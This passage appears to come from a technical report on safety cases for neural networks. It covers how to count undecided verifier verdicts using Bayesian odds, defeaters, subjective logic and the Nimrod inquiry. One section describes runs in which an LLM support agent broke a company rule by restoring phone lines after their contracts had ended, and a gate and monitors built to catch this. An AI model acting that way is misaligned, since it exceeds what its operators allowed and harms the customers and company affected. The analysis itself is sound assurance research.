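An unknown verdict multiplies the odds of a violation by (1 − s)/(1 − c). With a 90% prover this factor is 0.5, so the verdict is mildly reassuring, and with a 99% prover it is 5. When the prover and the search have equal success rates, as in the middle row, the verdict leaves the prior unchanged. A weaker search raises the factor, as a stronger prover does. If the search found only half of the violations, an unknown verdict from the 90% prover would also mean a 45% chance of violation.

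### Where the prior comes from

Critics object that nobody can check the prior. For a single property unlike any that came before, they are right. But when the developer has run a large batch of similar queries, the batch itself supplies most of what the calculation needs. Let V again be the share of queries with counterexamples and U the share left unknown. Since V = πs, the prior is V/s and the share of undetected violations is V(1 − s)/s. Dividing by U gives the probability that an undecided property is violated:

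V(1 − s) / (sU)

V and U are on record, so only s is in doubt, but the answer depends heavily on it. If s were 90% instead of 95%, with the same observed verdicts, the answer in the top row of the table would rise from 7.6% to 16%. If s were 80%, the answer would be 36%.

This formula can sometimes settle a comparison that bounds cannot, such as the one between the two certified CIFAR-10 networks. If every timeout was on a correctly classified image, the verifier found counterexamples on 10.92% of images and timed out on 6.58% for the smaller network, compared with 10.76% and 14.33% for the wider one. Suppose it finds 95% of violations in both. Then about 8.7% of the smaller network's timeouts are undetected violations, compared with 4.0% of the wider network's, and the expected shares of robust images are 72.0% for the smaller network and 74.0% for the wider one. The wider network has the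 higher expected share at any detection rate, provided the rate is the same for both.

That condition may well be false. If the verifier finds 95% of violations in the smaller network but fewer than about 81% in the wider one, the order reverses. A verifier that times out twice as often on the wider network could easily miss more violations there.

Measuring s is hard because nobody has a list of the violations that a search missed. Planted violations give only a rough estimate of s. A more direct method is to take a random sample of the undecided queries and settle them with much more computing time or other tools. Such checks are necessary when the search finds no violations, because V is then zero whatever the true rate of violations. This happened with one tool in König's experiment with tanh networks.

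Another error is to assume that the verifier and a separate attack miss violations independently. Suppose the verifier's built-in attack finds 90% of violations, the separate attack finds 95%, and the verifier proves 99% of true properties. If the two attacks miss violations independently, together they miss 0.5%, and with the 14.2% prior an unknown verdict means a 7.6% chance of violation. If the separate attack finds everything the built-in one does, together they miss 5%, and the chance is 45%. Gradient attacks tend to fail in the same places, so an assessor should measure how many violations the whole procedure finds instead of multiplying the miss rates of its parts.

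### From doubt about a property to a failure probability

The 7.6% is the probability that the network violates the property on at least one input, not the probability that it fails on any given input. A network that violates the property might fail on half of all inputs or on one in a billion, and the calculation so far does not distinguish between these cases.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for beliefs they can defend, then assumes the worst about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the position that engineers can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so expert judgement will continue to play a part. Suppose an expert is 99.9% confident that a system fails on at most one input in 100,000. In the worst case consistent with that belief,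 the remaining 0.1% is the probability that the system always fails. This doubt raises the probability of failure on the next input to about one in 1,000, a hundred times the rate in the expert's claim.

Tests can reduce this penalty. Let x be the probability that the network violates the property, and p the unknown probability that it then fails on an input in use. After n independent tests from the operational profile without a failure, the probability that the next input causes one is

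x p(1 − p)ⁿ / [(1 − x) + x(1 − p)ⁿ]

If p were large, the tests would almost certainly have produced a failure, and if p is tiny, it adds little risk. The worst-case value of p is in between, slightly above 1/n. After 3,000 failure-free tests, the probability of failure on the next input is therefore at most about one in 100,000 if x is 7.6%, and at most about one in 12,500 if x is 45%.

Both figures look much better than the bound of one in 1,000 that the 3/n rule gives for the same tests, but the 3/n rule requires no opinion about the network before testing. These figures assume that the network probably has no violations at all, and if x is too low, they will be too low as well. The tests must also be new, because the assessor has already used the results of the original search to calculate x.

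### Arguments with a testing leg and a verification leg

Safety engineers often support one claim with two separate lines of argument, or legs, hoping that each covers the other's weaknesses. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this with the older practice of building redundant systems to different designs. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much confidence a second leg adds in a simplified case.

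The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The testing leg is 4,602 tests without a failure, and it depends on an oracle to decide whether each result was correct. The verification leg is a successful proof, which depends on the specification being right. "Doubt" is the probability that the claim is false despite the evidence.

In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying 12% by 12%, as if the legs were independent, would give 1.4%, which is far too low. How the doubts are connected can matter more than their size. In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The final doubt is 0.02% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8% if it is always wrong in that case. Similarly, a local robustness query on an image classifier takes a test image's label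 as the correct answer, and tests on variations of that image usually rely on the same label, so a single labelling mistake can defeat both legs.

Littlewood and Wright also found that good news can reduce confidence:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Proof only | 96.59% |
| 10,006 failure-free tests only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Adding a successful proof to the tests raises the doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%. The assessor expects fewer than 1% of systems to be perfect, and an imperfect system almost never passes verification against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright conservatively assume that every system passes against a wrong one. A pass is therefore surprising unless the specification is wrong, so it raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7%. They concede that some of these starting beliefs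 look unrealistic and claim only that such reversals are possible, but that possibility means an assessor can't assume that an extra leg always helps.

The model includes a probability that verification fails on a perfect system, corresponding to 1 − c. But Littlewood and Wright analyse only the case in which both legs succeed, because some safety-critical industries would accept nothing less. To apply the model to an unknown verdict, an assessor would have to split its "not verified" outcome into "counterexample found" and "undecided". Treating the two as equivalent would greatly overstate the doubt when most undecided properties are true.

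### Combining local results cell by cell

A claim about a whole classifier has to combine a very large number of local results. The cell-based method that Zhao and colleagues introduced is one way to do this. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend it to images and robots. In its simplest form it has four steps:

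1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. The researchers choose the size by measuring how close together differently labelled examples come in the data.
2. Estimate how often inputs in use fall in each cell, by smoothing recorded inputs into a continuous distribution.
3. Estimate the probability of misclassification within each cell, usually by random sampling.
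4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here λ is the overall probability of misclassification, Opᵢ is the share of use that falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the misclassification probability in that cell. The method also combines the statistical uncertainty of the estimates into an upper confidence bound on λ.

Dong and colleagues tried it on three artificial sets of points in a square, the first of them divided into 62,500 cells:

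| Data | Error on ordinary test set | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

They attribute the lower estimates to the robustness of the classifiers. But if the test set represents real use, its error rate already estimates λ, so a tenfold gap for the sparse data is a warning sign. The likely cause is that the method gives each cell with no recorded examples whichever label the classifier predicts most often there. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method treats the wrong label as correct and records no errors. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would explain why the gap is widest for those data.

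A verifier can replace sampling in step 3. A fully proven cell has a λᵢ of zero, and in a partly proven cell the cautious choice is to count the unproven share as misclassified. (Dong and colleagues write that the proven share should be counted, apparently by mistake.) For cells that the verifier leaves undecided, an assessor can use the probability of violation instead of assuming total failure. Suppose these cells account for 2% of use, and 7.6% of them, weighted by use, contain violations. If the classifier fails on every input in the cells with violations, the undecided cells add 0.15 percentage points to the expected value of λ, instead of 2.

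Images have too many possible cells to examine one by one, so Dong and colleagues compress the images into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and examine a random sample of small regions around real images. They applied this to a simulated underwater vehicle that must recognise six objects in a tank. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, lowered the estimated probability of misclassification. On a real ground robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign, the same kind of training cut the average precision of detection from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that such a large drop can make the system less reliable overall. Comparing training methods this way is a weaker test of the reliability model than checking its estimates against failures counted in later use.

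The researchers explicitly assume that the recorded data represent real use, that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, and that the estimates for different cells are independent, which they admit is hard to justify in practice. For images, they also ignore the uncertainty in the profile and in the local estimates, and count only the uncertainty from examining a limited number of regions. They doubt that any equally rigorous method makes weaker assumptions.

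### Calculations that give implausible answers

Some researchers want to calculate confidence in an entire safety argument. As Nešić (2021) describes the idea, an assessor would accept a claim once the calculated belief in it exceeded a set threshold. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve such techniques for NASA, looking for cases where each gives an implausible answer. They found such cases for nine. For the other three, they lacked a suitable worked example to build on, so those techniques did not pass either.

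One common fault is that a calculation can hide missing or contrary evidence. Suppose a safety argument covers 21 hazards and a technique averages their scores. If 20 hazards have perfect evidence and the last has a counterexample, the average is still 95%. The result can also depend on how the analyst divides up the hazards. If an analyst assigns 99% confidence to each of 20 independent hazards and multiplies, the total is 82%. Grouping the same hazards into ten broader ones, again at 99% each, gives 90%.

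Graydon and Holloway found little evidence for the techniques. Most proposals offered only an example with a plausible result. One reported an experiment with 31 Master's students, and another reported a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate. Neither study could establish that high calculated confidence is associated with actual safety.

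The calculation for an undecided property avoids the averaging fault because a counterexample refutes the property outright. Its inputs are rates that a developer can measure, rather than impressions of how convincing an argument is. But Graydon and Holloway's main point still applies, because a correct theorem can give inaccurate answers when the inputs are poor. A developer can check the rates by collecting 100 undecided properties that the calculation gave about an 8% chance of being violated, then settling them with extra computing. If 45 are violated, the rates were wrong. This check works only for properties that someone can eventually settle, and the hardest ones may behave differently.

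Small doubts about individual properties also add up. If 60 undecided properties each have an independent 7.6% chance of violation, the chance that all 60 hold is below 1%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, part of which needed several independent claims to all be true. It suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might do better, although Littlewood and Wright's results show that shared doubts can remove much of that gain.

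Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single number can express confidence in a safety case, and that assessors should look separately at the positive case, the arguments against it and the remaining doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, nevertheless propose a new way to calculate probabilistic confidence, which they describe as simple, systematic and sound. Graydon and Holloway's standard would also require evidence that the method's answers are accurate in practice.

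When the parties cannot agree on a prior, a developer can do without one. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give the example of a component that must miss no more than 0.2% of stop signs, with 99.99% confidence. If it is only used as intended, it may miss at most 148 signs in 100,000 representative test images. If 0.05% of its inputs could come from outside the conditions it was tested for, for example because the signs were redesigned, the team assumes it fails on all of those inputs. The tests then have to show a failure rate below about 0.15%. An assessor could likewise assume failure in every undecided region, which would bring back the strict rule for those regions and avoid any argument about priors.

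## How assurance arguments record incomplete formal evidence

Reviewers usually read a safety case long after the verifier has stopped, so they can judge how the developer handled unknown verdicts only if the argument records it. The developer may have counted these verdicts as failures, tested the undecided inputs, added a fallback or estimated a probability. The notations for safety cases all have ways to mark missing support, but some of these leave the gap visible in the top claim and others close it without new evidence.

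### Notations and their marks for gaps

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents a safety case as a tree. The claim at the top is a goal. A strategy explains how the developer splits a goal into smaller ones, and a solution is an item of evidence, such as a verifier's log. Side notes give context, assumptions and justifications. The other common notation, claims-arguments-evidence, has much the same structure with different names. Engineers also use these notations for assurance cases, which extend the same kind of argument to properties other than safety. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), for example, shows part of a GSN security argument for a supermarket management system.

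Take the invented example from earlier, in which a verifier proved 940 of 1,000 robustness queries and left 60 undecided. In GSN the developer could write down the 60 in any of these ways:

- As an undeveloped goal. The box reads "the network is robust around the remaining 60 readings", and a hollow diamond below it shows that the developer has not yet supported it.
- As an assumption. The same sentence goes into an oval marked "A", and the argument continues as if it were true.
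- As an assurance deficit. The developer describes the gap in a separate entry, with its likely effect on confidence and the reason for tolerating it.
- As a challenge. Somebody attaches a counter-argument to the goal, or to the link between the goal and its evidence.

The assumption is the easiest element to misuse. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) treats assumptions more carefully. Its guarantees about AI agents depend on a theorem with six assumptions, and its assurance case lists what each one requires and which party should support it. By that standard, a developer could assume that "the sensor never reports a value outside this range", because the sensor's manufacturer can provide evidence. Assuming that "the network is robust around the remaining 60 readings" would not be acceptable, because nobody is better placed to check this than the developer, who has already tried and failed.

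Some useful assumptions are known to be false, such as that the network computes in exact arithmetic. *Understanding* (2026), which relates assurance practice to the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin, calls these "felicitous falsehoods" and suggests that safety cases should represent them more explicitly. A developer who assumes exact arithmetic would add a claim that rounding errors are too small to change any proven result, and support that claim separately.

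### An unresolved property as a defeater

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim or an inference might be wrong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A counterexample rebuts the claim that a property holds, while an unknown verdict only undercuts it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) also lists undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the evidence itself, such as a bug report about the verifier.

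Eliminative argumentation builds the whole case from defeaters. The developer lists the reasons why the top claim could be false and tries to eliminate each one. Confidence is the count of eliminated doubts, which for the example would be 940 out of 1,000. This does not mean the claim has a 94% probability of being true, because the count includes only the doubts that somebody thought of and gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a serious one.

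Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 starts from a positive argument and challenges it with defeaters. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) let each claim be true, false or unsupported. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported, and a parent claim is true only if all its subclaims are true. A single undecided query therefore makes the claim "the network is robust around all 1,000 readings" unsupported.

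Under these rules, a counterexample usually has the same effect on the claim above it as a timeout. A false subclaim leaves its parent unsupported rather than false, because the parent could still be true for another reason. An aircraft may be safe, for example, even if its network gives a bad advisory in a situation the aircraft never reaches. This is logically correct, but a reader one level up the tree cannot tell a violation from a timeout. Similarly, a claim with a defeater is unsupported whether somebody has confirmed the defeater or nobody has looked into it. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore direct the reader to the defeater. A confirmed defeater requires the developer to revise the argument and perhaps the system, while an unresolved one needs more investigation.

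A special kind of defeater keeps the three verdicts apart. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it targets, and its value determines the value of the claim:

| Verdict | Exact defeater: "some permitted input violates the property" | Claim: "every permitted input satisfies the property" |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | False | True |
| Violated | True | False |
| Unknown | Unsupported | Unsupported |

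Clarissa/ASCE, the software for Assurance 2.0, did not yet support this kind of reasoning in 2024. GSN has an extension for challenges, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that it treats a goal as either true or refuted and leaves experts to decide how much of the argument a refutation affects. A developer who uses GSN should therefore mark an undecided property as an undeveloped goal, and keep challenges for objections that somebody can argue.

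How an unknown verdict counts also depends on the wording of the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues note that if the top claim is "the system is safe", an unsupported result means that more work is needed, but if it is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", an unsupported result amounts to false. A developer who wants unknown verdicts to count as false can write the second kind of claim. For example, "the verifier has proven all 1,000 properties" is false if 60 queries are undecided.

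Assurance 2.0 also asks whether a piece of evidence discriminates between the claim and its opposite. One measure, from the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where E is the evidence and C the claim. For an unknown verdict, this is the logarithm of the factor by which the verdict multiplies the odds of a violation, with the sign reversed. In the previous section's example, it is about 0.7 for the 90% prover and −1.6 for the 99% prover. A sound proof would score plus infinity, because it is impossible when the property is false, and a valid counterexample would score minus infinity. Assurance 2.0 rates a claim as unsupported when the measure is near zero. That is the right rating for an unknown verdict in both cases, although a score of −1.6 is a good reason to investigate the property soon.

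### Accepting a residual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, allow a developer to finish a case with some defeaters left as residual doubts. For each one, the developer must consider the chance that it was wrongly accepted and the worst consequence if so, and show that the risk is below a threshold for concern. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold on its own, so the developer must eliminate or mitigate it. Minor doubts are each below the threshold but might exceed it together, so a class of them is manageable if its total risk stays below the threshold. Doubts are negligible if even a large number of them would not matter.

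Their example of a minor doubt is a proof obligation that an analysis tool cannot decide and that people review instead. They add that "10 might be OK, but not 100". Whether ten is acceptable depends on how often undecided properties turn out to be violated. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of violation, the chance that at least one is violated is 1% for ten and 9.5% for 100. If each has the 7.6% chance calculated for one example in the previous section, the chance for ten is about 55%. Human review also reduces the risk less for a neural network than for ordinary software, so a limit set for ordinary software would probably be too high for a neural network.

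Once a doubt is accepted as residual, the propagation rules count it as false, so the claim it challenged becomes true again if everything else supports it. Relabelling 60 defeaters as residual could therefore change the top claim from unsupported to true without anyone rerunning the verifier. Only the written justification for accepting each doubt prevents abuse. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the rationale, assumptions and severity of each defeater, including those the developer dismisses, so that a reviewer can reopen the question if an assumption changes. For an unknown verdict, the record should also name the tool, its time limit and the reason it stopped.

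A calculated confidence score offers little protection here. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate one only for arguments that people have already judged sound, partly in response to Graydon and Holloway's criticism of such calculations. In one of their methods, the doubt about a claim is the sum of the doubts about its subclaims, so, as they point out, deleting a subclaim raises the confidence score. If three subclaims carry doubts of 1%, 1% and 10%, the total doubt is 12%, and deleting the weakest subclaim reduces it to 2%. People checking whether the argument is sound should notice the deletion, because the two remaining subclaims no longer cover every case.

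### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), severely criticised the fleet's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", many with only a recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave its customer the impression that the task was complete and did not disclose these proportions at the handover.

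The ministry's project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself, on a basis Haddon-Cave considered manifestly inadequate. It rated the risk of a catastrophic fire from a hot-air duct as tolerable, and Haddon-Cave concluded that this duct had probably ignited the fuel on XV230. He also blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. In the previous section's terms, the people involved had a strong prior and did not let the open hazards weaken it.

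The hazard labels "open" and "unclassified" were accurate. The danger arose because people accepted the safety case without regard to those labels and later replaced them with a favourable rating that the evidence did not justify. Assurance 2.0 would have marked the top claim as unsupported while those hazards remained open, but someone could still have accepted them with a poor justification. A safety case that relies on a verifier should therefore give the number of undecided queries next to its top claim, and anyone who later changes a query's status should have to cite a new proof, test or analysis.

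Engineers could have closed many of the open Nimrod hazards by inspecting the aircraft and doing the recommended work, but a verifier may leave a query undecided however long it runs. The developer therefore needs a plan for queries that are never decided.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic replaces the three labels with numbers. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) explains that an opinion about a claim consists of belief *b* that it is true, disbelief *d* that it is false, and uncertainty *u*, which is committed to neither. The three add up to 1. An opinion usually also has a base rate *a*, the probability the assessor would assign without specific evidence. The opinion can then be converted to a single probability, *b* + *au*.

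This suits a partial proof well if the claim is about the next input in use. In the earlier example of a proof that covers 97% of operation, with nothing refuted, belief (*b*) is 97%, disbelief is zero and uncertainty (*u*) is 3%. The probability that the network passes lies between *b* and *b* + *u*, which matches the bounds from the partial proof. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses a rule under which negating a claim swaps belief and disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged, so the claim that the network will fail has zero belief, 97% disbelief and 3% uncertainty.

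Subjective logic fits less well when the claim is that a single property holds everywhere. A proof gives full belief and a counterexample gives full disbelief. Representing an unknown verdict as full uncertainty, the seemingly natural choice, makes the calculated probability equal the base rate, as if the verifier had never run. In the previous section's example, the network violates 14.2% of similar properties, so the base rate is 85.8%. After an unknown verdict from a verifier that proves 99% of true properties, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the property holds to 55%. An assessor could use 55% as a new base rate, but subjective logic doesn't supply that number.

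Another difficulty comes from the usual way of turning evidence into opinions. With *r* supporting observations, *t* contrary ones and a constant *W*, often set to 2,

b = r/(r + t + W), d = t/(r + t + W), u = W/(r + t + W)

If 3,000 tests pass and one fails, belief is 99.9%, disbelief is 0.03% and uncertainty is 0.07%. If the tests are representative, that is a sensible opinion about how often the network passes, but it is wrong for the claim that the network never violates the property, because one valid counterexample refutes that claim. The developer has to decide which claim the opinion is about before putting test results into the formula.

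### A ledger for several kinds of evidence

Assessors of AI agents face a similar problem, because they combine checks that observe different things. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proposes a ledger of obligations. Each entry specifies the system, the requirement, the runs to which it applies and the evidence that would be sufficient. An exact contract demands that the requirement hold on every possible run, under stated assumptions. A suite contract demands only that it apply to enough runs in a named collection and that the agent never break it there. A risk contract demands an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The ledger then gives each obligation one of three statuses:

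- Established, if the evidence meets the contract.
- Addressed but not established, if one of the methods in use can check the requirement but the evidence falls short.
- Unaddressed, if none of the methods can check it.

Huang tried this on 456 recorded runs from a benchmark in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acts as a telephone company's support agent and GPT-4.1 plays the customer. He added one method at a time:

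| Method added | What it looks for | Runs flagged by at least one method |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | A wrong final outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | Breaches of rules from the company's documents | 391 |
| Support check | Actions that the agent's own readings do not justify | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | Patterns typical of failed runs | 407 |

Some or all of the six runs that the monitor added may be false alarms, because they had all passed the benchmark and Huang set the monitor to give false alarms on at most 10% of runs. The four methods are also not independent. The monitor was trained on the benchmark's labels, so it flagged 161 of the same runs as the benchmark, compared with 93 expected by chance. Huang counts sources that share labels as a single source of evidence.

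He also states that the 49 runs without a flag are not evidence of compliance, because each method detects only the failures it targets. One run shows how a rule can miss a failure. The agent obeyed the rule to check usage before a top-up, but it sold the top-up after twice reading that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB and saying that plenty was left. The agent never broke this rule in the 181 runs where it applied, so the ledger lists the rule as established on the suite.

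Another method, a gate, flagged no additional runs but changed what the developer could claim. One rule forbids the agent from restoring a phone line after a record has shown that its contract has ended. The rule applied to 32 runs and the agent broke it in 30, but the benchmark scored 22 of those runs as successes. The gate checks each request to restore a line and refuses it if such a record has appeared. When Huang replayed the recorded requests, the gate rejected all 30. The exact guarantee comes from the gate's design, not from this replay. A forbidden request cannot be carried out as long as every request goes through the gate, the gate keeps the record, and nothing changes between the check and the action.

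The guarantee covers only what the record shows, so if the record is wrong, the agent can still restore a line whose contract has ended. It also applies only to the system with the gate, and the ledger still lists 30 violations for the system without the gate. For the other 19 rules, the ledger has no evidence on the gated system, because a refusal changes what the agent does next and Huang did not continue the runs past that point.

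The same statuses can describe a neural network verifier's results. A timeout leaves a property addressed but not established, and a tool that doesn't support the network leaves it unaddressed. But a property with a counterexample also counts as addressed but not established, as do 13 of the 20 rules here, so anyone who reads only the status will again confuse a violation with a timeout. The ledger avoids this with a column that gives the reason for each gap, such as an observed counterexample or absent evidence, and a summary of the ledger should keep that column.

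"Established on the suite" can also sound stronger than it is. The agent followed one rule in all 456 runs, which were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. Huang treats only the tasks as independent, so the formula for failure-free tests gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the violation rate. Treating all 456 runs as independent would lower the bound to 0.66%.

### A short argument written out

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a network with five sensor inputs controls part of a machine, and the system must give an unsafe output on no more than one in 10,000 inputs in use. A verifier has divided the permitted inputs into regions where the safety property is proven, refuted or undecided. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that a developer who needs a probability put it in the top claim and derive it within the argument.

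**Top claim:** given the stated operational profile, the system gives an unsafe output on at most one in 10,000 inputs, at 95% confidence.

The argument splits the input space into three regions according to the verifier's verdict. A supporting claim is that these regions cover every permitted input and that inputs on a boundary belong to the unresolved region.

| Region | Share of use | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
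|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | 97.5% | The network's output is always safe | The verifier's proofs, checks by a second tool, and tests on the real hardware | A bug or a rounding error that affects both tools |
| Refuted | 0.5% | The system never uses the network's output | Proof that the membership test and switch work, and a safety analysis of the fallback | Mistakes in the analysis of the fallback |
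| Unresolved | 2% | The output is unsafe on at most one in 1,000 inputs | 3,000 representative tests without a failure | Rare failures that the tests missed |

Only the unresolved region contributes, so the bound is 2% × 0.1% = 0.002%, or one in 50,000, which is five times better than the requirement.

The developer would record the entries in the last column as defeaters. The rare failures in the unresolved region can stay as a residual doubt, because the calculation already allows for them. But the developer has to address possible flaws in the proofs by arguing that the proofs are reliable, because the calculation counts no failures in the proven region. If the network failed on one in 10,000 inputs in that region, the total would rise to almost 0.012% and the system would miss its requirement.

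Two more doubts concern the environment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds a category for these, contextual doubt, and mentions monitoring during operation as one way to manage them. If the share of inputs in the unresolved region rose to 10%, the evidence would at best barely support the top claim. The system already checks whether each input lies in the refuted region, so it could also count inputs in the unresolved region and alert the developer when their share reaches, say, 5%. The probabilities do not apply to an attacker, so the case must also state as context that nobody can manipulate the sensors, and show why.

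The other ways of counting unknown verdicts would each change the third row. Under the strict rule, the developer could claim only that the system is unsafe on at most 2% of inputs, which is far from the requirement. Sending the unresolved inputs to the fallback as well would reduce the calculated bound to zero, but the fallback would then make 2.5% of the decisions instead of 0.5%. An assessor who believed that the unresolved region probably contains no failures could justify a figure lower than 0.1%, but would have to add that belief to the argument as a claim with its own evidence.

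### What machine-learning guidance provides

Guidance on machine learning helps developers less with undecided properties than the general literature on assurance cases does. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a process in which either formal verification establishes the required properties or the developer goes back to collect more data or retrain the network. An undecided property fits neither outcome, because the developer cannot claim that it holds and does not know whether anything needs fixing. Calinescu and Paterson later helped write AMLAS (2021), the University of York's guidance on safety cases for machine-learned components.

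Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that robustness around individual inputs provides no evidence that an autonomous vehicle as a whole is robust. They recommend writing specifications that contribute directly to the safety case. If they are right, a developer should check that a property matters to the top claim before spending weeks trying to resolve an inconclusive result about it.

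ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning (2024) sets objectives for verifying that a trained model is stable and robust. A reviewer who knew only that a developer had followed either document would not know which queries ended in an unknown verdict or how the developer counted them, so the safety case has to include that information.

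Bloomfield and Rushby are more specific about residual doubts. They name undecided proof obligations and set a condition for accepting them, but they wrote mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls, whose developers are expected to understand them almost completely. A developer who applies their approach to a neural network should agree with the regulator, before running the verifier, on how many undecided properties are acceptable and what evidence each one needs. Otherwise it is tempting to set the limit just above the number the verifier leaves undecided.

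## Whether unknown verdicts undermine verification-based claims for advanced AI

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 neurons each, and verifiers can still need hours to settle one property of one of them. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time, can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Sceptics therefore doubt that anyone can base a safety claim about such a model on formal verification. Their argument has five steps:

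1. A claim that a model is safe because someone has verified it needs a sound proof of a property that matters to safety.
2. Nobody has such a proof for a frontier model.
3. A verifier that attempts one will run out of time or memory, or produce bounds too loose to decide anything.
4. An unknown verdict does not prove the property.
5. The claim therefore has no formal support.

If the first four steps are right, the fifth follows, and the developer can't call the model verified. The model may still be safe, and the developer may have other evidence.

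When every large model gets an unknown verdict, the verdict provides very little information about any one of them. If the verifier can never prove anything at this scale, then by Bayes' rule only the search for counterexamples can change the odds of a violation. If that search would find 20% of violations, finding none lowers the odds by 20%. The failed proof attempt adds nothing, because it would have failed whether or not there was a violation.

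### Models too large to verify and harms nobody can define

Some of the obstacles come from size, and more computing or better algorithms might eventually remove them. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, so splitting the inputs into smaller sets doesn't help a verifier much. Computing bounds on the network's values also works badly, because the bounds get looser at each layer. If each layer made them only twice as loose (an invented figure), they would be about 10²⁴ times too wide after 80 layers. Even among small image classifiers, the wider of the two certified CIFAR-10 networks had more than twice as many timeouts as the other.

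The other obstacle is that nobody knows how to write the query. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues for formal guarantees but acknowledges this difficulty. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed model of the world. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but that would need a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

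A faster verifier would not help when the specification is missing. Recording the result as an unknown verdict would also be misleading, because the verifier never received a query. In a safety case, the developer should leave the claim undeveloped and give the missing specification as the reason, so that nobody expects a longer run to settle it.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, considers two critiques the most substantive. One is *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson. The other is *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a 2024 talk in which Zac Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification and favours a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

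Critics mostly focus on the problem of specification. A proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. To prove that a model will never help anyone make a dangerous virus, a developer would have to define which genomes are dangerous, and biologists can't yet calculate that from the sequence alone. Human behaviour raises the same problem. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model certain to include everything people might do.

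Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring a proof that covers all of them. This is sound if the set is large enough. But the larger the set, the fewer actions the verifier can prove safe. Similarly, including advisories that the network never gives made the closed-loop analysis of collision avoidance harder to complete. A set that included every way a person might misuse information would probably rule out most useful answers.

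### Guarantees that allow for an unproven part

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach guaranteed safe AI. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a complete proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, they would accept an estimate of that bound if it converges as computing time increases.

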